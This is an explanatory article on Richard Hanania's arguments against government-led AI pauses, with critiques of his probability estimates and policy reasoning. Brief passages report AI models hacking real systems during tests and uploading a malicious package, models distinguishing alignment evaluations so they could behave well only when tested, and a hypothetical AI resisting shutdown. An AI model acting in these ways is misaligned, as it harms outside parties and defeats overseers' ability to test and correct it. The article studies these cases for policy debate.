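# Richard Hanania on AI pauses, regulation and government policy

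## Who is Richard Hanania, and what is the dispute over pausing or regulating AI?

Richard Hanania is an American political scientist and writer who has argued since early 2023 that artificial intelligence will probably not wipe out humanity. He does not rule this out, and he welcomes people who work on the engineering side of the problem, but he opposes the campaign to have governments take control of the industry.

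Hanania has a law degree from the University of Chicago (2013) and a doctorate in political science from the University of California, Los Angeles (2018). He is president of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, a think tank he founded in 2020, and publishes essays in *Richard Hanania's Newsletter*. His first book, *Public Choice Theory and the Illusion of Grand Strategy* (2021), is about who shapes American foreign policy. In *The Origins of Woke* (2023), he traces "wokeness" largely to civil rights law. The book won him a following among Republican policy-makers, and he contributed to Project 2025, the conservative plan for a second Trump administration. He has since turned against Trump. In *Kakistocracy* (2026), he attacks populist movements, which he thinks tend to hand power to the corrupt and the incompetent. He has also written opinion pieces for *The Boston Globe*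 since 2025.

In August 2023 *HuffPost* reported that Hanania had written for far-right publications under the name Richard Hoste between 2008 and the early 2010s. He acknowledged the articles and called his old beliefs repulsive. Several journalists, including Adam Serwer in *The Atlantic*, doubted that he had changed much.

Hanania is not an authority on machine learning and has not claimed to be. In his first essay on the subject, *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), he described himself as "a complete novice" and warned readers that his confidence was low. But he does not think specialists have much of an edge. He told a reader who worked in the industry that knowing the present state of the technology does not reveal what a superintelligence could accomplish or whether its goals would suit human beings.

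### The claim that AI could kill everyone

The argument Hanania is answering usually starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A paperclip company builds a machine that surpasses people in general intelligence and can make itself smarter. The company's executives ask it to maximize the number of paperclips, expecting a more efficient factory. The machine takes the instruction literally and starts turning the universe into paperclips. It has no ill will toward people, but it can make paperclips from their atoms.

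Hanania retells the paperclip story fairly and identifies its key step, which is that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off and a reason to gather resources. A system told to raise advertising revenue instead of making paperclips would have both reasons too. The danger therefore depends only on somebody building a very powerful machine with a badly specified goal, even if the machine isn't malicious.

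Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future. Hanania writes mostly about extinction. He calls people who think AI has a good chance of killing everyone "AI doomers". The label is often pejorative, but he applies it to people he likes and reads.

Hanania asked the economist Robin Hanson why people can't simply tell an AI to behave, in a podcast interview published with a transcript as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023). He had been listening to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky had said that nobody knows how to have a computer copy a strawberry, molecule by molecule, without destroying the world in the process. Hanania asked why a machine that can understand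 that order can't also understand "don't make us regret this". He soon saw a flaw in his own suggestion, since dead people regret nothing. Hanson added that the machine might instead rearrange people's brains so that they never regretted anything again.

Hanson did not think the example showed that doom was likely. A human employee given an odd assignment has limited resources and works among people who would object to being harmed. Hanson expected the same limits to apply to any AI that shared the world with a million others of similar ability. The genie is frightening because the story supposes there is only one. He put the chance of a sudden AI takeoff ending the world below 1 percent.

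### Four responses to the risk

People who take the danger seriously still disagree about what to do, and talk of "AI safety" often runs together four quite different activities.

Technical safety research aims to build AI systems that do what people intend, and to detect when they don't. It requires no new law and need not slow anyone down. Voluntary restraint means that a company chooses to hold back a model or delay training the next one. Its weakness is that a competitor that doesn't wait gets ahead.

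Legal duties bind every developer within a jurisdiction but let development continue. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to report certain serious incidents to regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in this duty and warns that incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret the text in light of its purpose. The United States has gone less far. As of March 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), Congress had passed no explicit regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which most AI products run, and an executive order from President Trump had limited what the states could do. A few state laws and older principles of liability still applied. The major companies also kept national security officials informed of their progress,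 a kind of "off the books" oversight that falls somewhere between voluntary restraint and law and gives the government a role even without a statute.

A compulsory pause goes further than any of these. The state forbids developers to build more capable systems, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. A pause is any halt or delay in developing more capable AI, so a company can also pause voluntarily. Some campaigners now want no end date. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, published in September 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism.

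The best-known pause proposal is an open letter of March 22, 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then one of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

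The letter asked for a voluntary pause first and a compulsory one if that failed. It also called for new regulators, rules on liability and public money for technical safety research, so it included all four responses. A reader could support one of its demands and reject another. The six months passed without a general halt, and no government imposed one. There is no known statement by Hanania on the letter itself.

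### Public choice and regulatory capture

Hanania already believed in public choice theory when he came to this dispute. The theory explains politics by assuming that officials, voters and lobbyists respond to their own incentives, much as buyers and sellers do. On this view, people considering a new government power have to ask who will hold it, what those people stand to gain and who will influence how they use it, as well as what a wise government would do with it.

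One outcome the theory predicts is regulatory capture, in which firms or other groups come to steer the agency that is supposed to regulate them. American aviation is a standard example. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and what they could charge. Over the next four decades it approved no new major long-distance carriers, although many companies applied. The existing airlines had a great deal at stake and tracked every ruling, while passengers lost a little on each ticket and hardly any attended a hearing.

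Hanania's 2021 book applies public choice to foreign policy, where the interest groups are generals, weapons manufacturers and foreign governments rather than airlines. He mentions the book briefly in the paperclip essay, where he says that treating states as unitary, rational actors "actively misleads us". His point there is about how badly people model complex systems, and he does not use it to argue against AI regulation.

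In September 2026, Doescher (2026) wrote in an opinion column, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, that the leaders of the frontier laboratories had themselves called on Washington to regulate the industry and slow development. Public choice theory gives a reason to suspect self-interest, since costly rules tend to weigh hardest on smaller rivals. But the request alone does not show what motivated it, and the head of a laboratory may both fear the technology and profit from the regulation.

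### What Hanania has written about AI

Hanania developed his views in public and changed some of them along the way. He read Bostrom and others on AI risk around 2017, felt what he calls a deep dread, obsessed over the subject for a few weeks and then got on with his life. When he returned to it, his first objection was that intelligence may have diminishing returns. He argued that extra intelligence adds nothing to solving some easy problems and hardly helps with some very hard ones, such as conquering the world. A computer can master chess by playing itself repeatedly because the simulated game is the same as the real one. A machine trying to take over the world would need a simulation of the world, and could check its accuracy only by testing it against the real world, which it would not yet control. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the argument with approval in *Richard Hanania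 on AGI risk* (2023).

Several readers disagreed, pointing out that killing everyone is easier than controlling everyone, and that a machine able to design a virus would not need to understand the politics of California. Hanania called these the most important comments he had received and withdrew part of his case, writing that complexity theory now seemed the wrong lens. He also concluded that the danger was one more reason to shut down research into engineering viruses. This applies to biological research, not AI research, but it suggests that he has no blanket objection to halting dangerous science.

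Hanania ended up preferring the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the argument. Pinker had pointed out that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science as much, because experiments and clinical trials would still take time. Hanania noted that a superintelligence able to destroy humanity would still be possible, but it would arrive later, leaving more time to work on alignment.

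His main writings and interviews on AI are these:

- **By February 2023:** *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, on diminishing returns to intelligence.
- **February or March 2023:** replies to readers of the paperclip essay, with several concessions.
- **March 14, 2023:** the podcast interview with Robin Hanson, dated by Hanson's own list, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*.
- **About March 2023:** *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, an email exchange with Steven Pinker that grew out of the paperclip essay.
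- **Between March 2023 and June 2025:** *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the fullest statement of his position.
- **June 28, 2025:** a debate of nearly two hours with Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, dated by Metacast's *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira* (2025).

The exact date of the central text, *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, is uncertain. Hanania cites Hanson's idea of "betterness" in it, and in the Hanson interview he says he had discovered Hanson's side of the debate only very recently, so the essay is probably later than March 2023. It must predate the debate *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, because Shapira links to it there and works through its objections one by one. In the essay, Hanania also mentions that the Pentagon had recently debunked UFO reports, and the Defense Department published a long review doing so in March 2024, so 2024 is the most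 likely year.

Hanania estimates a chance of about 4 percent that AI will wipe out humanity and that people can do something about it. The calculation is rough and he admits he made up the numbers, but he considers the result high enough for people to work on the problem. He applauds doomers who take programming jobs and treat the danger as an engineering problem, as long as they do not lobby for the government to take charge of the industry.

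## Why does Hanania oppose slowing AI through government?

Hanania thinks the danger from AI is fairly small and that frightening politicians about it could be very harmful. He makes both claims in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He spends most of the essay on the first claim, which is based on a calculation. The second gets one paragraph near the end, although his policy conclusion depends on it.

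### The eight arguments

Hanania admits that he has always found the doomers' arguments somewhat compelling and has disbelieved them mostly by instinct. He concedes this could be motivated reasoning, since he would hate to drop his other subjects for a narrow technical one. In the essay, he tries to explain why his instinct might still be right.

Hanania argues that skeptics need only one of their objections to be true. If there are ten objections, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are false is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. That leaves about an 89 percent chance that the doomers are wrong, even though each objection is unlikely to be true.

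He goes on to list eight objections that do not sound crazy to him, each with one of his made-up probabilities.

| Objection | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Intelligence has massive diminishing returns, so a super AI gains little advantage over people | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial, for example by telling the model to use common sense | 30% |
| An AI seeks power only if somebody programs it to | 25% |
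| AI will simply be benevolent, because reason and morality go together | 10% |
| A super AI will find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
| Super AIs will check and balance one another | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely, perhaps for lack of training data | 35% |
| "Intelligence" is a misleading idea, and there are only abilities specific to each domain | 35% |

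The objection about power-seeking comes from Pinker, who joked that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. For the last objection, Hanania cites Hanson's essay on a "betterness explosion", a parody in which people hope to discover the secret of making everything better at once. Hanson argues that intelligence, like betterness, may be one word for many separate things.

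In this model, AI ends humanity only if all eight objections are false. The chances that each is false are 0.75, 0.70, 0.75, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.65, and their product is about 0.12. Hanania then puts the chance that nothing can be done about the danger at 40 percent. If a solution does exist, he puts the chance that politics will keep people from reaching it at 40 percent too. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.6 twice leaves about a 4 percent chance that the danger is real and people can avert it.

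Hanania estimates a 12 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. This includes roughly 5 points for futures in which nothing would have helped and 3 for futures in which politics blocked the remedy. The 4 percent figure covers only the remaining futures, in which people could have saved themselves.

Hanania's larger figure, 12 percent, is the one to compare with other people's estimates. It falls within the range of 10 to 25 percent that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives for the leaders of the industry, who keep building AI anyway. Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's wording may cover outcomes short of extinction, so his figure is only loosely comparable. Nobody has a scientific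 way to determine these odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and Hanania doesn't claim to have one.

### How much the sum depends on its assumptions

Multiplying the eight numbers is valid only if the objections are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. They clearly aren't independent, since if an AI never seeks power unless somebody programs it to, alignment is probably easier too. Hanania notices the overlap. He asks whether the power-seeking objection is just a subset of the one about easy alignment, and says that the objections about diminishing returns and about the nature of intelligence are "pretty close". Dropping the less likely member of each pair would have given him 22 percent instead of 12, and 8 percent instead of 4.

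The extreme case is full nesting, where each weaker objection can be true only if the stronger ones are. The chance that at least one objection is true is then 35 percent, the probability of the strongest. That leaves a 65 percent chance of doom, or 23 percent after the two deductions. Dependence can also raise the chance that at least one objection is true, if they tend to be true in different futures. The eight probabilities sum to 180 percent, which is enough to cover every possible future. The same eight inputs are therefore compatible with a chance of doom anywhere from zero to 65 percent, and only the essay's assumption of independence narrows that range.

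The usual fix is to make each probability conditional on the failures before it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories*, which has much the same structure as Hanania's sum. They describe four ways for humanity to survive: the science stalls, humanity bans the research, powerful AIs have goals that leave people alone, or people can reliably detect and disable the AIs that don't. They compare these to four biased coins tossed in turn, where the first heads means survival and four tails mean destruction. With fair coins, the chance of destruction would be about 6 percent. But each coin's bias has to be estimated for a world in which the earlier ones landed tails, and in that world the chance of heads may be much lower. Grossi (2025) argues in reply, in *What are the odds?*, that the relations between these ways of surviving make doom more likely than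 it might first seem, and that treating doom as a measurable risk hides how uncertain the question is.

The calculation also requires that any one objection, if true, be enough to save humanity. A permanent halt in research before AI becomes dangerous would be enough, but other objections on the list might not be. Hanania himself writes that rival super AIs would create dangers as well as opportunities. He had also already conceded to readers of the paperclip essay that killing everyone is easier than ruling everyone, which makes diminishing returns less reassuring. If each objection, when true, had only an even chance of preventing extinction, the result would be 38 percent before the deductions and 14 percent after them. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it assumes that extinction is certain if all eight objections fail, when humanity might still survive.

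| Assumption | AI ends humanity | AI ends humanity, and people could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanania's own sum | 12% | 4% |
| Dropping one objection from each pair that he says may overlap | 22% | 8% |
| Full nesting | 65% | 23% |
| Each true objection has only an even chance of saving humanity | 38% | 14% |
| "Research stagnates" set to zero | 19% | 7% |

Hanania responds to the overlap problem by arguing that there are more ways to divide arguments and invent new ones than to combine them. If he listed every way alignment might be solved and gave each a probability, he says, the case for doom would look worse. This is the weakest step in the essay, because splitting an argument into parts should not change its total probability. Someone who believes alignment has a 30 percent chance of being trivial, then lists six independent routes to that result at 10 percent each, ends up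 with 47 percent without having learned anything new. Wholly new arguments could lower the probability of doom, but someone has to produce them.

A reader objected under the essay that the method works equally well in reverse, because there are many ways for AI to kill everyone and only one has to happen. If ten independent routes to extinction each had a 20 percent chance, Hanania's formula would put the chance of doom at 89 percent. The symmetry isn't perfect, since a few of his objections, such as research stalling early enough, would rule out every route at once. Others, such as AIs checking one another, would rule out only some. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that any single multiplication of factors obscures differences between mechanisms. It also treats gradual, permanent disempowerment as a possible outcome that needs no catastrophe. Hanania's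 list is aimed at an AI with the wrong goals that wipes people out, and it offers much less against a slow loss of control.

A disagreement about the burden of proof underlies the arithmetic. Hanania thinks the burden falls on whoever tells an elaborate story. He compares doomers to people who believe that aliens have visited Earth, who must assume, among other things, that beings capable of interstellar travel can't avoid appearing in grainy photographs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the burden on the skeptics, who also need a story about the future in which very powerful systems either never arrive or exist for thousands of years without destroying humanity. Neither rule settles much, because "AI will kill everyone" and "something on this list will save us" are both specific predictions.

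### Whether the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes the inputs

The stagnation objection has held up worst over time. Hanania gave it 35 percent, tied for highest on the list, and suggested that research might run out of training data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to past progress on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

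Later evidence concerns pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text and when a shortage of data should hurt most. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

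Progress could still stop next year, and "indefinitely" is a claim about the long run. But the stall would have to come before AI grows dangerous, and there is less time left for that each year. Setting the objection to zero, which is harsher than the evidence requires, changes the totals to 19 and 7 percent. In the 2025 debate, Shapira gave each of the other seven objections its own chapter but left this one out, though the two men discussed the progress of AI capabilities for over twenty minutes.

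The evidence on whether alignment is easy is more mixed. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

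This bears directly on Hanania's suggestion that developers could just tell a language model to use common sense. The models had signs that something was wrong but carried on with the task. The incidents are weaker evidence about power-seeking, since the models were doing a hacking task that people had given them.

Alignment tests may also be getting less informative. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a research note for METR, had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test can behave well just for the test, so even if alignment is easy, it becomes harder to confirm. If a reader cut this objection from 30 percent to 10 and also removed stagnation, the totals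 would rise to 24 and 9 percent.

The other six inputs hardly change. Faster progress across several measures is some evidence against the idea that there are only domain-specific abilities, but it doesn't show how useful extra intelligence is in the physical world. It also doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be kind, bargain with people, or keep its rivals in check.

### From a 4 percent risk to a policy

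Hanania's reason for opposing the political campaign to slow AI is separate from his calculation, and would hold even if the calculation were off by a fair amount. He expects AI to be a massive boon if it doesn't destroy humanity, because he finds it hard to think of many voluntarily adopted technologies that didn't make the world better in the long run. He argues that if doomers scare enough influential politicians and business leaders, they could delay a better future indefinitely, as happened with nuclear power. He also thinks delay carries its own risk of extinction, because a superbug or nuclear war may finish off humanity if it stays as stupid as it is now.

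Hanania gives the record of past technologies too much weight. Leaded gasoline and cigarettes turned out badly, and much of the damage from lead fell on people who had not chosen it. The record also has a selection effect, since nobody would be around to remember a technology that had killed everyone. But it supports the claim that ordinary new technologies usually turn out well, so blocking one usually means losing some benefit.

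Nuclear power gets only one clause in the essay, but it is a better example than that suggests, though also a more complicated one. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do, mostly through air pollution, so more people died in countries that gave up reactors and burned coal instead. Public fear and tightening rules were only part of the reason for the shift, though their effect has lasted for decades. American utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. France, meanwhile, went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants. The comparison shows that excessive alarm can do serious harm and be hard to reverse, but not that alarm about AI is excessive. Even the worst reactor accident leaves survivors who can change the rules, while the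 doomers' central claim is that a failure with superintelligence would not.

Hanania never compares the harm from slowing AI with the harm from not slowing it, and without that comparison, a 4 percent risk is not enough to decide whether to slow down. *The Economics of p(doom)* frames the question as how much a planner would be willing to pay to eliminate the risk. As a rough calculation, a 4 percent chance of extinction for about 8 billion people amounts to 320 million expected deaths. Suppose a pause would remove a tenth of that risk, saving 32 million lives on average. Suppose also that advanced AI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, so each year of delay would result in 6 million deaths. The pause would then save more lives than it loses if it lasted less than about five years. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, that limit would fall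 to about six months.

Those assumptions are all invented, and the answer depends on them. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse, which favors a temporary pause. It also makes permanent stagnation far worse, which is why Hanania's case depends so heavily on the word "indefinitely". Campaigners who want a two-year halt are asking society to give up much less than those who want a permanent ban.

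His point about superbugs and nuclear war is sound but incomplete. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also acknowledge that advanced AI might make humanity less likely to be destroyed by other means. But Axios lists AI making biological weapons easier to design among the dangers, so faster AI development could lead to a superbug sooner, as well as a cure.

Campaigners can also dispute the two deductions, because neither is a fact about the technology. One is the 40 percent chance that nothing can be done. If AI is what kills people, they could choose not to build it, unless one assumes that somebody always will, which is a political judgment. *AI Survival Stories* counts a ban as one of the four ways to survive, though a hard one, because the whole world would have to agree while each player gained by defecting. All eight of Hanania's objections are about machines and research, and none concerns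 a ban.

The deduction for politics is even more open to objection. Hanania lowers the figure because he sees a 40 percent chance of political failure, but lobbyists work to change that chance. If they reduced it to 20 percent, the share of the risk that people could prevent would rise from 4 to about 6 percent, with no change in the danger itself. He could answer that lobbying might just as easily produce bad laws that slow AI without making it safer. That would fit his general distrust of regulators, but he doesn't make the argument in the essay. The deduction also fits poorly with the remedy he prefers, since programmers looking for narrow technical fixes need little from politicians.

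### Company delays and state control

Hanania objects to "lobbying for government control over the industry". This objection does not cover a company that slows its own work. By late 2026, two of the leading laboratories had announced or proposed limits on their own work.

In late July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. The signers asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

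In August, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to stop AI development voluntarily, and warned that lawmakers would step in if they did nothing (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). Howell argued in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) that AI leaders should look for solutions within their own companies and stop passing the problem to politicians.

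On November 30 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. On the same day Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and require proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each limit. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

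No official ordered Anthropic's delay, and the company can end it whenever it likes, so Hanania's objection to government control does not apply. His worry about alarm might apply, since he says doomers could scare business leaders as well as politicians, but he was worried about an indefinite delay and this one has an end date. The delay's drawbacks and benefits are both probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

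It is less clear whether Hanania's objection applies to OpenAI's plan. Limits that laboratories agree among themselves are voluntary, but each laboratory would want to know that the others were complying, and a company that refused to join could overtake them all. The staff letter seeks government help with these problems, and if governments enforced the limits, the plan would be much closer to the control that Hanania opposes. He wrote his essay well before any of these proposals, and it doesn't discuss company delays. He also has no known published comment on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt.

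## How does Hanania judge government attempts to manage AI?

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania's only explanation of what he expects governments to get wrong if they take charge of AI is a clause about nuclear power. He says more about state control in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant?* (2024), where he doubts that Washington will seize the industry and describes circumstances in which slowing AI down might be right. He doesn't mention public choice theory by name in either essay. His most detailed account of how regulation goes wrong is *The Origins of Woke*, a book about civil rights law that he is not known to have applied to AI.

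He also has no known published statement on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, California's AI safety bill SB 1047, President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, chip exports to China, or the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over safety terms.

### State control and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the decade. He urged the United States to stay ahead of China and expected the government to take over the leading laboratories once it understood what they were building.

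Hanania summarizes this timeline as superintelligence by about 2027. He accepts that date for the sake of argument, and also accepts that superintelligence could give a country a military edge. He thinks the right policy then depends on whether researchers can solve alignment in the few years left and whether China makes AI a priority, which gives four cases.

| | China pays little attention to AI | China makes AI a priority |
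|---|---|---|
| **Researchers can solve alignment in time** | No reason to slow a technology with such large benefits | Secure the laboratories and race ahead, as Aschenbrenner advises |
| **Researchers can't solve it in time** | The United States can slow down on its own | Seek a deal with China or, failing that, race, though even the winner may doom humanity |

The closest Hanania is known to have come to endorsing a pause is in two conditional statements. He writes that if alignment is too hard to solve quickly, "perhaps what we should do is slow this train down". He also says he is more optimistic than most people about reaching an agreement with China to slow AI research, if Americans decided that was best. Neither statement is a proposal. But only a government could negotiate such an agreement, so his objection to lobbying for state control does not rule out every state-led slowdown.

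Hanania is optimistic about a deal because of how he thinks governments make decisions. Political scientists distinguish a "logic of consequences", in which officials choose whatever best serves their goal, from a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look at what their peers are doing. Hanania thinks the second describes China better, and his main evidence is biotechnology. Supporters of genetic enhancement had warned that China would soon engineer a generation of super babies. But after He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies and Western ethicists protested, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for it. Americans, meanwhile, can select embryos and hire surrogates with few restrictions.

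American talk of an AI race could start one if China follows Western cues. Hanania worries more about American officials reading Aschenbrenner than about Xi Jinping doing so, because the officials might come to treat AI as mainly a matter of national security, and China would then copy them. He suggests quietly tightening security at the laboratories.

The biotechnology example shows that China doesn't pursue every possible advantage, but both governments were treating AI as strategic well before Aschenbrenner wrote. China announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 on military grounds. Hanania anticipates part of this objection by saying that Chinese agencies publish reports on many subjects without making them priorities. His point about reports is fair, but it doesn't address the export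 controls, which had already given China the cue he hoped to avoid.

His fear about Washington has held up better. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration. In it, he told the president that America had to win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already used the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. This is awkward for anyone who shares both of Hanania's concerns, because the race rhetoric he considers dangerous is also a leading argument against the regulation he dislikes.

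Hanania thinks Aschenbrenner also overestimates the American government. Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would never leave something as powerful as superintelligence to private companies. Hanania replies that people could have said the same about the internet, yet Washington let Google become the country's main curator of information. He attributes this partly to ideology, since one major party favors small government and the other cares somewhat about civil liberties. He gives more weight to the system's many veto points, stages where someone can block a drastic measure that lacks wide support.

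Events have mostly supported Hanania on this point, since the government has not taken over the AI labs. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

But veto points restrain Congress more than they restrain a president who already has the legal powers he wants to use. The Pentagon ended its 2026 standoff with Anthropic by designating the company a national security supply chain risk. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls this legally dubious and notes that Congress stayed largely absent. The designation was far short of a takeover, but officials put heavy pressure on a leading laboratory without the broad consensus that Hanania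 thought drastic action would require.

### How agencies and courts stretch a law

Veto points also did little to stop the growth of government that Hanania describes in *The Origins of Woke*. He argues that officials and judges turned civil rights law into something Congress had explicitly rejected. He made this argument earlier in the essay *Woke Institutions is Just Civil Rights Law* and discussed the legal history with law professor Gail Heriot in an interview called *The Law that Banned Everything*.

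The main example is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. While Congress was debating it, a hearing officer in Illinois ruled under a state law that Motorola could not use an ability test that more white than black applicants passed. Heriot explains that senators responded by adding a clause to protect such tests and another that limited violations to intentional discrimination.

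Within a few years, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was telling employers that a test could be illegal if it screened out more people of one race than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). From then on, an employer whose test had this effect, known as disparate impact, had to show "business necessity", which meant, as the Washington Examiner's *Reviewed* explains, that the test predicted job performance.

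Almost any way of hiring favors some group. Heriot's example is a doughnut shop that asks for experience in the trade, which favors Cambodian Americans, who are more likely to have it. Hanania concludes that if everything is potentially illegal and the government can't pursue everyone, officials can pick their targets. He adds that people who go into civil rights enforcement tend to be "extremely woke", so their views shape what the law means in practice.

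Employers and others then start avoiding things that are legal. Hanania's book mentions the worry that the phrase "great view" in a property listing might seem to exclude blind buyers. His point was that fear of the law makes people censor themselves. He never said the phrase was illegal, as he explained in a reply reprinted in the blogger Scott Alexander's post *Highlights From The Comments On "The Origin Of Woke"*.

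The legal history is the strongest part of the book. Quillette's *Civil Rights and Wrongs* (2023) calls many details of that history eye-opening but doubts that civil rights law produced the wider culture Hanania attributes to it. The history is also complicated by Congress itself writing the disparate impact standard into Title VII in 1991, by which time elected politicians had accepted much of what the agency and the Court had done.

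Hanania also concedes that judges and officials first stretched the law for reasons unrelated to its wording, chiefly guilt about the treatment of black Americans. Vague wording makes this kind of expansion possible, but judges and officials also need a motive to pursue it. With AI, public fear could push them to interpret a modest law broadly.

An administration that stretches a law also gives the new power to the next administration. Hills (2026), in *Ending the "Woke" Wars*, finds Trump's orders against "illegal DEI", or diversity programs, similarly vague to President Nixon's affirmative action rules for federal contractors. The Washington Free Beacon's *Meet the Trump Official Working To De-Wokify Civil Rights* reports that Trump's second administration used civil rights law against diversity programs. Many conservatives had expected the administration to shrink the law, as Hanania wanted.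 People who support a new AI regulator therefore have reason to consider how their opponents would use it.

### California's SB 1047

Alexander brought Hanania's book *The Origins of Woke* into the debate over AI. He reviewed it in 2024 and, about a week later, used it to examine SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Hanania replied to the review but did not mention AI or the bill.

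The bill covered few models. According to Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, the version that passed the legislature applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount of computing, and Google's Gemini Ultra about half, so the rules were aimed at the next generation. Developers of covered models would have had to:

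- protect them against theft and other cyberattacks;
- build in a way to shut them down;
- write and certify a safety plan, and review it every year;
- take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

The draft that Alexander discussed in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* defined those harms narrowly, as an AI helping people make weapons of mass destruction, causing more than $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or committing some other crime on a similar scale by itself. The draft also barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, which would have been a compulsory pause for that model. Alexander thought this clause needed clarifying, since a company can't test a model it hasn't trained.

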